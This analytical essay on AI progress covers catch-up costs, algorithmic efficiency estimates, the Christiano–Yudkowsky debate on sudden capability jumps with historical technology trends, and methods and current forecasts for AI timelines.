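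Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of catching up every year, whether or not the follower contributes to either. The leader's models can also help if others have access to them, as when Leela Zero used ELF's networks. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The follower's costs then exclude whatever the leader spent to make those answers good.

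### Catch-up time

Suppose that reaching some level of capability cost the leader C, and that the cost of reaching it falls by a factor d every year. After t years it is C / d^t. A follower with a budget of B can afford it when C / d^t = B, which gives

catch-up time = ln(C/B) / ln d.

A cautious estimate of d is 4.2, which is a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency multiplied by 1.4 for cheaper chips. The chip figure is slightly below Epoch AI's 49% a year. A fast estimate is 14, which replaces the threefold gain with the tenfold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the whole training process. If the leader spent a thousand times the follower's budget, the follower catches up in ln 1,000/ln 4.2 = 6.91/1.44, or about 4.8 years, in the cautious case and ln 1,000/ln 14 = 6.91/2.64, or about 2.6 years, in the fast one.

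The date when a small team can repeat a leader's result depends on the logarithm of its budget, so even a large increase brings that date forward by a few years at most. In 2017, one consumer card running for a year supplied 1/1,700 of the compute needed to repeat AlphaGo Zero. If that gap shrank 4.2-fold each year (d = 4.2), the card's owner would have had to wait 5.2 years. If 500 volunteers had each run such a card all year, the gap would have been 3.4-fold and the wait about ten months, more than four years shorter.

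Go also gives a rough check on d. ELF's prototype dates from April 2018, and the final version of Wu's paper from November 2020. A 50-fold saving in compute over at most 31 months is at least 4.5-fold a year, even without better chips. But the compute needed did not fall smoothly, because much of the saving came from one person's paper. A follower who had begun a year earlier would have needed far more compute than the formula predicts.

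### Training GPT-2 in a minute and a half

Volunteers have also cut the time it takes to train a language model, although an old and small one. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a 124-million-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its prediction error on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. That is roughly the level of GPT-2, according to *Turbo-Muon* (2025). The first record was 45 minutes. *Aster* (2026) reports a time of 95.2 seconds on the same hardware, which is 28 times faster. The contest began in mid-2024, so training has become about seven times faster each year.

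Part of this gain comes from code that keeps the chips busier, so the number of operations has fallen less than the training time. The contestants also tune everything to one target on one machine, and some of what they find is probably useless elsewhere. But at least one result has proved useful at full scale, so companies can evidently learn from hobbyists as well as the other way around. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its large model Kimi K2 using Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters that came out of the contest.

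AI systems have also found improvements. Aster cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight attempts by rewriting low-level code, and two earlier systems had each made a gain of about 1%. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) uses the contest to test whether AI agents can reproduce improvements that people have already made. If they become good at this, following will take even less work, since much of it consists of implementing other people's ideas.

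### How fast do algorithms improve?

Several estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given performance falls about three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. Epoch AI found a 2.8-fold fall per year, which means the compute needed halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold in 2025. A study of prices for open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, found about threefold.

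The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, gives a far higher figure in its essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, the essay tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach it and measures how fast that minimum fell. On a weighted average across levels, the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, which means it halved about every two months.

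The result depends heavily on which model reaches each level first. If that model wasted compute, as ELF arguably did in Go, later ones look like rapid progress. In replies to readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author preferred the median to the average because outliers affect it less, and pointed to three levels without the suspect models, where the compute needed still fell 16- to 26-fold a year.

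Distillation probably explains some of what remains. A small model trained on a large model's answers needs little training compute of its own, and the method does not count the compute used to train the large model. Followers who can get such answers do need less compute, so the essay may be right about how much compute it takes to catch up, but that would be weak evidence of how fast the leaders' algorithms improve.

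The table combines each estimate with a 1.4-fold yearly gain from cheaper chips.

| Estimate of yearly algorithmic progress | Gain per year | d | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5-fold | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 5.6 | 4.0 |
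| Highest estimate in Cunningham and colleagues | 10-fold | 14 | 2.6 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 84 | 1.6 |

The first row matters less than it seems to for a team chasing a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues measure the gain by the compute that the old method needed, so the larger figure applies to a team trying to match what was once a very large run, even if its own budget is small. For language models, most of the plausible values fall between about two and five and a half years.

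### Open-weight models

Most people who catch up with the leading language models do so by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Once one company catches up and releases its model this way, anyone with enough hardware can run or adapt it.

The companies that publish their models are rarely small. Meta, which released Muse Spark Open, is one of the four companies that build most of the data centres. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax are small only compared with OpenAI, which spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai on research and development compute. The revenue gap is similar. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Anson Ho* finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, each Chinese firm earns about a thirtieth as much as each of the two American ones.

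The formula gives a rough estimate of the lag from such a gap. The budget needed to reach an old target shrinks while these companies' budgets grow, so d has to be multiplied by the yearly growth of the follower's budget. If a follower starts 23-fold behind and triples its spending each year, its lag is about 15 months with d at 4.2, ten months with d at 14, and seven months at MIRI's rate.

These lags are calculated, and real ones could be shorter or longer. Distillation would shorten them. Release dates can also make followers look closer than they are, because a leading laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

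### Where catching up fails

The formula assumes that the follower knows what to do. The AlphaGo Zero paper described the method but not how many machines had generated the training games. Pascutto first assumed that the 64 graphics processors it mentioned were the whole system, and estimated that the training would take seven years on a single card, which was about 240 times too low. That omission affected only his planning. If a laboratory keeps the method itself secret, a follower has to rediscover it and go through failed experiments, just as the leader did.

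The leader also keeps advancing. Suppose its budget grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI's *Publications* reports for Anthropic's spending on compute, while a small project's budget stays the same. Each year of the leader's progress then makes the next target four times as expensive. With d at 4.2, falling costs take almost a year to offset that increase, so the small project needs about two years to match one year of the leader's progress. With d at 14, it needs about a year and a half. It eventually reaches each milestone, but falls further and further behind the leader.

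KataGo's history shows that the level a small team must reach can keep rising even when no laboratory is competing. KataGo overtook ELF and Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days of training. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its later networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days, or 29 times as many. Volunteers have supplied most of the computing since November 2020. KataGo's training site lists 1,385 contributors and 93 million games, although five people generated 37% of those games. In 2026 KataGo's highest-rated network came from a company-sponsored researcher, who trained it mostly on the volunteers' data with a new optimizer. The network's file name suggests that the optimizer was Muon, which came from the speedrun.

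Some abilities still require a lot of compute after training. In Go, doubling KataGo's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points, and Tian and colleagues found a gain of about 200 for ELF. A team that downloads the leader's network but runs it with an eighth of the leader's compute will therefore have a player roughly 450 to 750 points weaker. Downloading a language model likewise doesn't close the gap if the model does its best work only when it can reason at length or run many attempts in parallel.

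Run-time compute is getting cheaper too, but perhaps more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents. If cheaper chips add another factor of 1.4 each year, a thousandfold gap would take seven to eight years to close. Small models that match older large ones will shorten that wait for any fixed task. They will help less if a small team wants to run as many agents as a leading laboratory, because the laboratory can use the cheaper models too.

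## Whether neglect explains sudden jumps

The copies of AlphaGo Zero closed a lead that DeepMind had opened in about two years. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the size of that lead. They disagree more deeply about what made it possible and whether anything similar could happen in a well-funded field.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano thinks DeepMind got so far ahead because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". His argument runs roughly as follows:

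1. Where few people work on a problem, they leave many improvements unfound, and a large team can make several of them at once.
2. When a technology could be very valuable, people invest in it while it still works badly, and they find the easy improvements early.
3. AI that could transform the economy would be extremely valuable.
4. Many well-funded groups will therefore be working on it long before it arrives, and large jumps will be rare by then.

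He describes this as a change from innovation to industry. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then many people were building aeroplanes. His argument is about what usually happens, and in 2021 he still gave a chance of about 30% to a fast transition, in which world output doubles within a single year before it has ever doubled within four. World output now takes about 25 years to double.

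Money alone should produce smaller jumps in a crowded field. By the formula ln k / ln g, a company that enters a field of small projects with 1,000 times their budget gains ten years of progress if effective compute there had been doubling annually. Nobody can enter the AI industry with that advantage, since a thousand times Anthropic's recent quarterly spending on compute would be about a third of world output over the same period. A rival with ten times the budget would gain about ten months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. But a new idea could produce a large jump without a budget a thousand times larger, so Christiano also has to assume that ideas in a crowded field mostly bring small gains.

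He allows that money could still speed up progress sharply in one case, if using AI to improve AI remained as neglected as Go had been and spending on it then rose from the level of a few individuals to $10 billion within a few years.

### The case of nuclear weapons

Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what is plausible. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

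Christiano argues that even the jump to nuclear weapons required enormous spending by a country that already accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He also thinks the first bombs gave much less of an advantage per dollar than per kilogram. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness, though its evidence on cost is weak.

Yudkowsky objects, as he did to measuring progress in Go by handicap stones, that almost any event can look ordinary on the right graph. A reader makes the same complaint in the discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an AI Impacts essay. If one smooth measure is enough to call progress gradual, no technology could ever count as an exception. Cost per unit of explosive power matters to a military budget, but explosive power per unit of weight also matters, because a bomber can carry only so much.

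The bomb also shows that a jump can follow neglect even when it comes from one of the most expensive projects of its time. According to Grace, scientists seem not to have understood that such a weapon was possible until it was already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project then cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so spending rose steeply within a few years, as it did in Go on a much smaller scale. People cannot smooth out progress by investing early in something they do not yet know is possible.

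### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky mainly argues that similar technology need not produce similar results. AlphaGo added little to existing methods but still broke the trend in playing strength. A system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may therefore perform much less than 95% as well as one with all 20. He asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's value, or the currency that came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth of its transactions.

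Thresholds are one reason for sudden jumps. A nuclear pile just short of a chain reaction produces very little power, but slightly more material makes it produce far more. Yudkowsky sees something similar in human evolution. The step from monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft.

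Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so it could miss an easy improvement in that ability for a long time, whereas AI companies look for such improvements every day. Yudkowsky replies that a small change in design evidently can bring a wide range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that the comparison with evolution deserves little weight. That seems right for judging the speed of AI progress, since nobody knows how closely AI research resembles evolution, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's point about small changes in design.

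Yudkowsky also doubts that investors notice what matters in time. Financial markets have far more participants than AI research, yet in his view they reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande in 2021. A field can also employ many people without trying many new ideas. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation, and that most of them were adapting existing methods to another language or making small refinements. If so, counting researchers overstates how thoroughly a field has searched for improvements.

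Finally, a technology may earn little until it is nearly complete. A driverless car that can handle 99% of situations is almost worthless on an ordinary road. But investors put billions into driverless cars before the cars worked reliably, which supports Christiano's view. They could do this because the finished product was easy to imagine, and the results of an unfamiliar approach to AI may not be.

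### When a small group redirects a large field

A method from a subfield where few people work can also change the direction of a crowded field. Whether the Wright brothers worked in a neglected field depends on how broadly one defines the field. Few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. If people define the field only after a surprise, they can always define it narrowly enough to attribute the surprise to neglect.

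Deep learning began its rise this way in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet. Much of the field soon switched to deep neural networks. Yet AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend in error rates, although that trend covered only two years. A small group can evidently change a field's direction without causing a large jump on the field's main measure.

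Christiano expects new methods to start out worse than the old ones and then improve faster. In an important field, people notice and fund the new method before it takes the lead, so an observer can track both methods and predict roughly when the new one will overtake the old. The AI Impacts essay on patterns supports the claim that new methods start out worse, finding that first versions are almost always poor. The clearest exception is again the nuclear bomb, whose builders worked in wartime with very scarce material and had to solve many practical problems before their first test.

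Transatlantic travel shows how one technology overtaking another can still look like a jump. Passenger ships had been getting steadily faster for about eighty years. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of the fastest liners in 1909, but no aeroplane could take the record until one had the range to cross the ocean. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ship, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. People could have predicted this by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from the record for ships alone.

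Yudkowsky cited a more recent example, EfficientZero, which in 2021 learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, about two hours' worth. By one estimate, the earlier program MuZero would have needed four times as much data. Christiano was not very surprised, because few people had worked on learning these games from so little data, and progress on the problem had already been fast. But he agreed that his argument depends on where transformative AI comes from. He expects it to come from research with far more people and money than language models had in 2021. If it came from a field as small as EfficientZero's, his argument would give no reason to rule out a large jump.

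### Jumps in 38 technological trends

AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have progressed suddenly, partly by paying for suggestions from the public. It examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, their results give at most a rough upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred years. Many of these came from sparse or irregular data. After judging which ones clearly departed from the earlier trend, the researchers kept 20, including 14 of at least a hundred years. Ten events produced those 14 jumps:

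| Event | Measure | Approximate jump in years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | The first of several record pyramids |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | 400 | One engineer's unprofitable project |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Replaced delivery by ship, for about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The same promoter kept raising money |
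| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A weapon meant to frighten a city |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aeroplanes gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | A new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per unit of weight | 7,000 | New physics and sudden spending |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 | A missile must fly fast to fly far |
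| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

Neglect explains some sudden jumps better than others. Hardly anyone had wanted a ship as large as the *Great Eastern*, which never filled its holds, or a gun that fired 25 miles into the air at the expense of accuracy. But governments and companies cared a lot about crossing the Atlantic quickly, and the jumps in crossing speed came from new methods that reached a threshold.

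AI Impacts did not test whether neglected technologies jump more often, and Grace lists this as an open question. The closest evidence comes from loosely dividing the trends by what they measure. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Six measures close to a product's purpose had two jumps in total.

This fits Christiano's view, since companies usually try hardest to improve a product's main function. But a builder can often make something larger or taller by sacrificing other qualities, without any new discovery. The way a field progresses could also determine how many people work in it, since a field with many small, profitable improvements attracts more workers than one that needs a single great insight. In that case, hiring more people for a field that needs a great insight would not make its progress smooth.

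Large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend, so most progress was gradual even in a sample chosen for its jumps. Still, 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. The sample omits Go, although *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts list that describes it as a particularly important case to check. The lead in Go was between five and sixteen years, so it might or might not reach ten.

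### AI progress since 2021

For a heavily funded field, Christiano predicts steady improvement on broad measures, short leads, and new methods that attract money before they become dominant. Yudkowsky considers jumps more likely but doesn't predict when they will come, because he thinks most of the future is hard to predict. Several years without a jump don't refute his view, but they should lower confidence in it if it implied a substantial chance of a jump each year.

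Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano gives a 10% chance of a large jump in any year and Yudkowsky gives 30%. A jump triples the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, while a year without one multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. One jump therefore offsets between four and five years without one. This is why Christiano objected when Yudkowsky cited single surprises without counting the many unsurprising results.

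The broadest record of AI capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at around 15 points a year instead of 8. The rise has been steady since September 2024, at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

The lack of a ten-year jump on this index is weak evidence against sudden jumps, because ten years of progress at the earlier rate would be about 80 points, roughly twice the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Smaller jumps are a fairer test. A model that came a year early would have stood about 14 points above the trend, and the rise since 2024 has been too steady to include such a jump. The record therefore favours Christiano on sudden jumps, though it covers only a few years.

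The change of slope is harder to assign to either side. A forecast that extended the old trend from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, or two years of progress at the old rate. For planning, that error is as bad as missing a two-year jump, and it keeps growing. Changes like this are common in the AI Impacts sample. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the yearly rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour soon after the first jet-propelled car.

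Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, probably caused much of the speedup in AI progress. OpenAI released the first version of its model o1 in September 2024, a few months after the estimated start of the speedup, but that estimate relies on a handful of record scores and could easily be off by a few months. Since then, models that don't reason have gained 6 points a year, compared with 8 before the speedup. That comparison exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because laboratories moved much of their effort to the new models. Still, training compute was already growing about fivefold a year before 2024, so continued growth at that rate cannot explain why progress sped up.

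Yudkowsky can point out that a change of method broke the trend in one of the best-funded fields. Christiano can answer that the method came from a leading laboratory and produced a steeper trend rather than a sudden jump. Christiano also said in 2021 that AI was unlikely to look very different within five years. Reasoning models arrived within three years, but they use the same kind of network as their predecessors, so it is debatable whether they count as very different. On balance, the steeper trend is evidence against the view that old trends would continue unchanged, but only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory, which is about much larger breaks.

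### Sudden gains on single tasks

An index can rise smoothly even if individual abilities improve suddenly. Suppose an index averages 50 tests, and each month AI systems go from 0% to 100% on a different one. The index rises by a steady 2 points a month. OpenAI's o3, for instance, raised the ARC-AGI record sharply while the broad index kept rising steadily.

A sudden gain on one test can also come from gradual improvement at the steps it requires. If a task takes ten steps and a system gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. It completes the task 60% of the time if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and 90% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Progress therefore looks sudden to a user who needs the whole task done, but steady to a researcher who measures single steps. The user's view may matter more for judging danger, because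 completing an attack on a computer network is harmful in a way that completing nine of its ten steps may not be.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore both conclude from the same results that they were right, unless they agree on a measure beforehand. A broad index can test a forecast of the industry's average progress. Testing Yudkowsky's warning about thresholds requires tracking the most important abilities separately, in enough detail to show whether the underlying steps also improved suddenly.

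### Evidence that would decide the dispute

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether there was a jump inside DeepMind, how many designs the team tried, and how good the second-best one was. A long series of slightly better designs would suggest that outsiders saw a jump mainly because they saw only the finished program. The published ratings are partial evidence. They rose by about 2,000 Elo points in several steps from AlphaGo Fan in 2015 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, a yearly rate five times the earlier one. But they don't cover the months before the match with Fan Hui, when the program first overtook its rivals.

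A stronger test would take a random sample of technologies, define each field before looking at its progress, and compare jumps with earlier spending. It should also measure each gain in more than one way. If the 352-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to the Transformer had come all at once, it would have equaled over eight years of progress in a field where effective compute doubles annually, but only about two years in one where it grows fifteenfold a year. Well-funded fields would then show fewer ten-year jumps even if their ideas produced equally large gains.

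A funder could separate the effect of funding from the nature of the problem by choosing a set of neglected problems and giving large budgets to half of them by lottery. If progress jumped on most of the funded problems and hardly any of the others, neglect would explain much of the difference between sudden and gradual progress. The experiment would not show what happens in a field that is already well funded. There, the relevant evidence is where each major advance came from. Christiano has said that a big AI application would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area. One such case would be stronger evidence than another surprising result in a game, especially if the leading laboratories had worked on the same application and failed.

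His prediction about world output is precise but less useful as a test. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many useful AI systems out of the economy, so output could grow slowly even while the technology improved smoothly. If output doubled within a single year, the result would come too late to help anyone prepare.

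## Forecasting when teams and budgets change

Anyone who wants to prepare for a jump needs a forecast from before it happens. In Go, several people had made one.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a program might beat a top player without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like making predictions. Brundage collected more hopeful views. The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the 2011 trend and expected superhuman play in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved one form of two-player poker, predicted it would take five years at most. Alex Champandard recalled that game-AI specialists at a gathering around then generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

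AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so Yamashita's forecast was only a year off, but he was partly lucky. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) gives the program Zen's rank on the KGS server as 1 dan in 2009 and 5 dan in 2012, a gain of one and a third ranks a year. At that rate, a program would have reached 9 dan, the notional amateur rank of a top professional, by 2015. But the leading programs gained only about one rank in the next three years. Extending that slower pace from 6 dan in 2015 gives Coulom's date of 2024. His forecast fitted the recent record of small projects better than Yamashita's did, but it was eight years too late because a funded laboratory entered the field.

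Coulom's forecast for Go might have been right if no large industrial laboratory had taken on the problem. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), an unnamed researcher at one such laboratory argues that Go would have taken nearly ten years on academic budgets. This is one person's judgement in hindsight, and it is probably too pessimistic, because neural networks had already improved the Go programs Zen and Facebook's darkforest by January 2016.

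Bowling was right, but an upper limit of five years is easier to meet than a specific date. The specialists gave no date, but they correctly named the cause, so their view was the most useful of the four to anyone who could find out what Google was doing. These four views are anecdotal, and Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on Go. He also reported the optimistic forecasts after Fan Hui's defeat, when people had reason to remember them.

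### An input-adjusted trend

Coulom and Yamashita both forecast a single record. An input-adjusted trend takes account of changes in staff, compute and data, and a forecaster can build one in four steps:

1. Keep separate performance records for small and large budgets, as Brundage proposed. Beside each result, note the number of people, the training and run-time compute, and the amount and source of the data.
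2. Estimate what each input adds. For compute and data, this means training or running the same program with more and with less. Few projects have enough history to do the same for staff, so the forecaster usually has to borrow figures from a similar field.
3. Assign a probability for each year that a funded laboratory enters, and guess its budget.
4. Forecast the record with and without the laboratory, then weight the two forecasts by that probability.

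Suppose a benchmark for scheduling railway repairs rates programs on an Elo-type scale (the numbers here are invented). The best small project scores 2,000 points, human experts score 3,000, and the record rises by 100 points a year. If that trend continues, programs will reach expert level in ten years. Tests show that each doubling of effective compute adds 100 points, so effective compute must be doubling every year. Half of that growth comes from cheaper chips and half from better algorithms. A simulator supplies all the data needed.

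A laboratory now enters with 100 times the compute and ten times the research effort. It starts research immediately but needs a year to get its chips running. The budget formula, ln k / ln g, gives ln 100 / ln 2, so the compute is equivalent to 6.6 years of the old trend, or about 660 points.

The research effort pays off more gradually. If algorithms had been improving at a steady rate a, then t years after effort rises to k times its old path, the Jones equation puts efficiency ahead of its old path by a factor of

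(k^λ − (k^λ − 1) × e^(−βat))^(1/β).

Here k is 10 and a is 0.35, the continuous rate at which efficiency doubles every two years. With the constants for the chess program Stockfish (λ = 0.392, β = 0.476), the factor is 1.5 after one year, 2.1 after two and 2.6 after three. At 100 points per doubling, those factors correspond to roughly 60, 105 and 140 points.

| Years after entry | Small projects | Gain from compute | Gain from research effort | Laboratory |
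|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 660 | 60 | 2,820 |
| 2 | 2,200 | 660 | 105 | 2,965 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 660 | 140 | 3,100 |

If the laboratory enters today, it passes the experts in a little over two years instead of ten. If the chance of entry is 15% a year, the chance that some laboratory enters within four years is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. Any laboratory that does so reaches 3,000 points within five years, so the chance that a laboratory beats the benchmark by then is also 48%.

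This figure needs an error range. In a slow case, the laboratory could bring only 30 times the compute, each doubling could add only 50 points at that scale, and the extra staff could achieve nothing without more experiments. The laboratory would then gain about 245 points and need seven and a half years. Giving this case a weight of one quarter lowers the five-year chance to 36%. Varying the yearly chance of entry from 5% to 30% moves the five-year chance between 14% and 57%. Without a laboratory, the chance is close to zero, because even 150 points a year would take almost seven years. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether a laboratory will enter, which cannot be determined from past performance.

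The method would have improved a forecast for Go but still underestimated progress. Grace's figure of 100 points per doubling implies that a hundredfold increase in computing would have lifted Crazy Stone from 1,929 to about 2,600, some 300 points below Fan Hui. DeepMind also used a better technique. A forecaster should therefore leave more room for progress to be faster than predicted, especially when a promising technique has just appeared.

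### Signs that a laboratory is entering

In Go, outsiders could see the neural-network technique about ten months before DeepMind's match with Fan Hui. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh published a neural network that, according to Chess Programming Wiki, beat the traditional program GnuGo in 86% of games without any search. Ten days later, DeepMind published a more accurate network. That same month, *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players.

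| Sign | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Strong when several specialists in one problem join the same laboratory, as David Silver and Aja Huang did at DeepMind. General job advertisements reveal little. |
| Papers | Fairly strong, with months of warning, but many exploratory papers lead to no large project, and secretive laboratories may publish nothing. |
| Prizes | Weak. The Ing prizes for Go ran until 2000 without attracting a large company. |
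| Commercial value | A fair guide to whether companies will invest eventually, but a poor guide to when. Go had little commercial value. |
| Cluster orders | Strong evidence of total computing power, sometimes two years ahead, but weak evidence of its purpose. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first networks on only 50 graphics processors. |

A forecaster can use a sign to update the probability of entry by comparing how often the sign appears before an entry with how often it appears at other times. Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper on railway repairs, and such papers appear before 60% of entries but in only 10% of years without an entry. The paper multiplies the odds of entry by six. If the chance was 15% before the paper, the odds rise from 0.18 to 1 to 1.06 to 1, which is a 51% chance. These rates are also invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

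### When budgets are already large

New entrants matter much less in general-purpose AI, because none can start with a hundred times the leaders' budget. Forecasters instead have to estimate how fast the leaders' own inputs will grow.

Even large increases now seem to change the pace gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, because laboratories were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. This was about 50% faster, but Greenblatt found no very large jumps.

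*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies an input-adjusted trend to the same measure. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with compute; otherwise, better algorithms would make up part of the loss. As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the relationship is the same in both families. The paper uses OpenAI's spending projections to estimate how long a slowdown would delay progress.

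Going from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take one working month requires 4.3 doublings. At 135 days per doubling, that takes 1.6 years. At half the growth rate, it takes 3.2 years, a delay of 1.6 years.

### Current forecasts and their inputs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published forecasts with some of the earliest dates. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and introduced a simple way to calculate the date.

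Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI already doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The date is sensitive to the starting point. With the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported and a doubling time of 3.5 months, it is mid-2027. With a present speed-up of 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and his five-month doubling time, it is spring 2030.

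The full model includes AI's help with research and trends in compute and human staff, whose growth slows in later years. Brendan Halstead warned that the input data had not changed since December 2025 and that he now expected more spending. Since August, the project's dates have also assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so they do not apply if governments or companies choose to slow down.

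These dates moved again in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's reaction that an "intelligence explosion" would happen "in 2027 after all". *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a commentary on the new forecasts, disagrees with the project and puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It also asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace.

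Paul Christiano, who had expected mostly continuous progress, now expects it to become very rapid soon. This is consistent with his position in the dispute over whether progress will come in jumps, because continuous progress can still be fast. But the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important data. And if AI's help stays at its present level, progress will continue at twice the old speed rather than keep accelerating.

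The philosopher Toby Ord expects inputs to contribute less to progress, and predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*. Laboratories could expand reinforcement learning quickly because it used so little compute at first. In early 2026, Ord thought they could increase this compute about tenfold before it matched that of the first stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Further growth would require much larger total budgets. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that each halving of a model's remaining error takes a million times the compute. The small-model experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply about 1,700 times, so the strength of his argument depends heavily on how one measures error.

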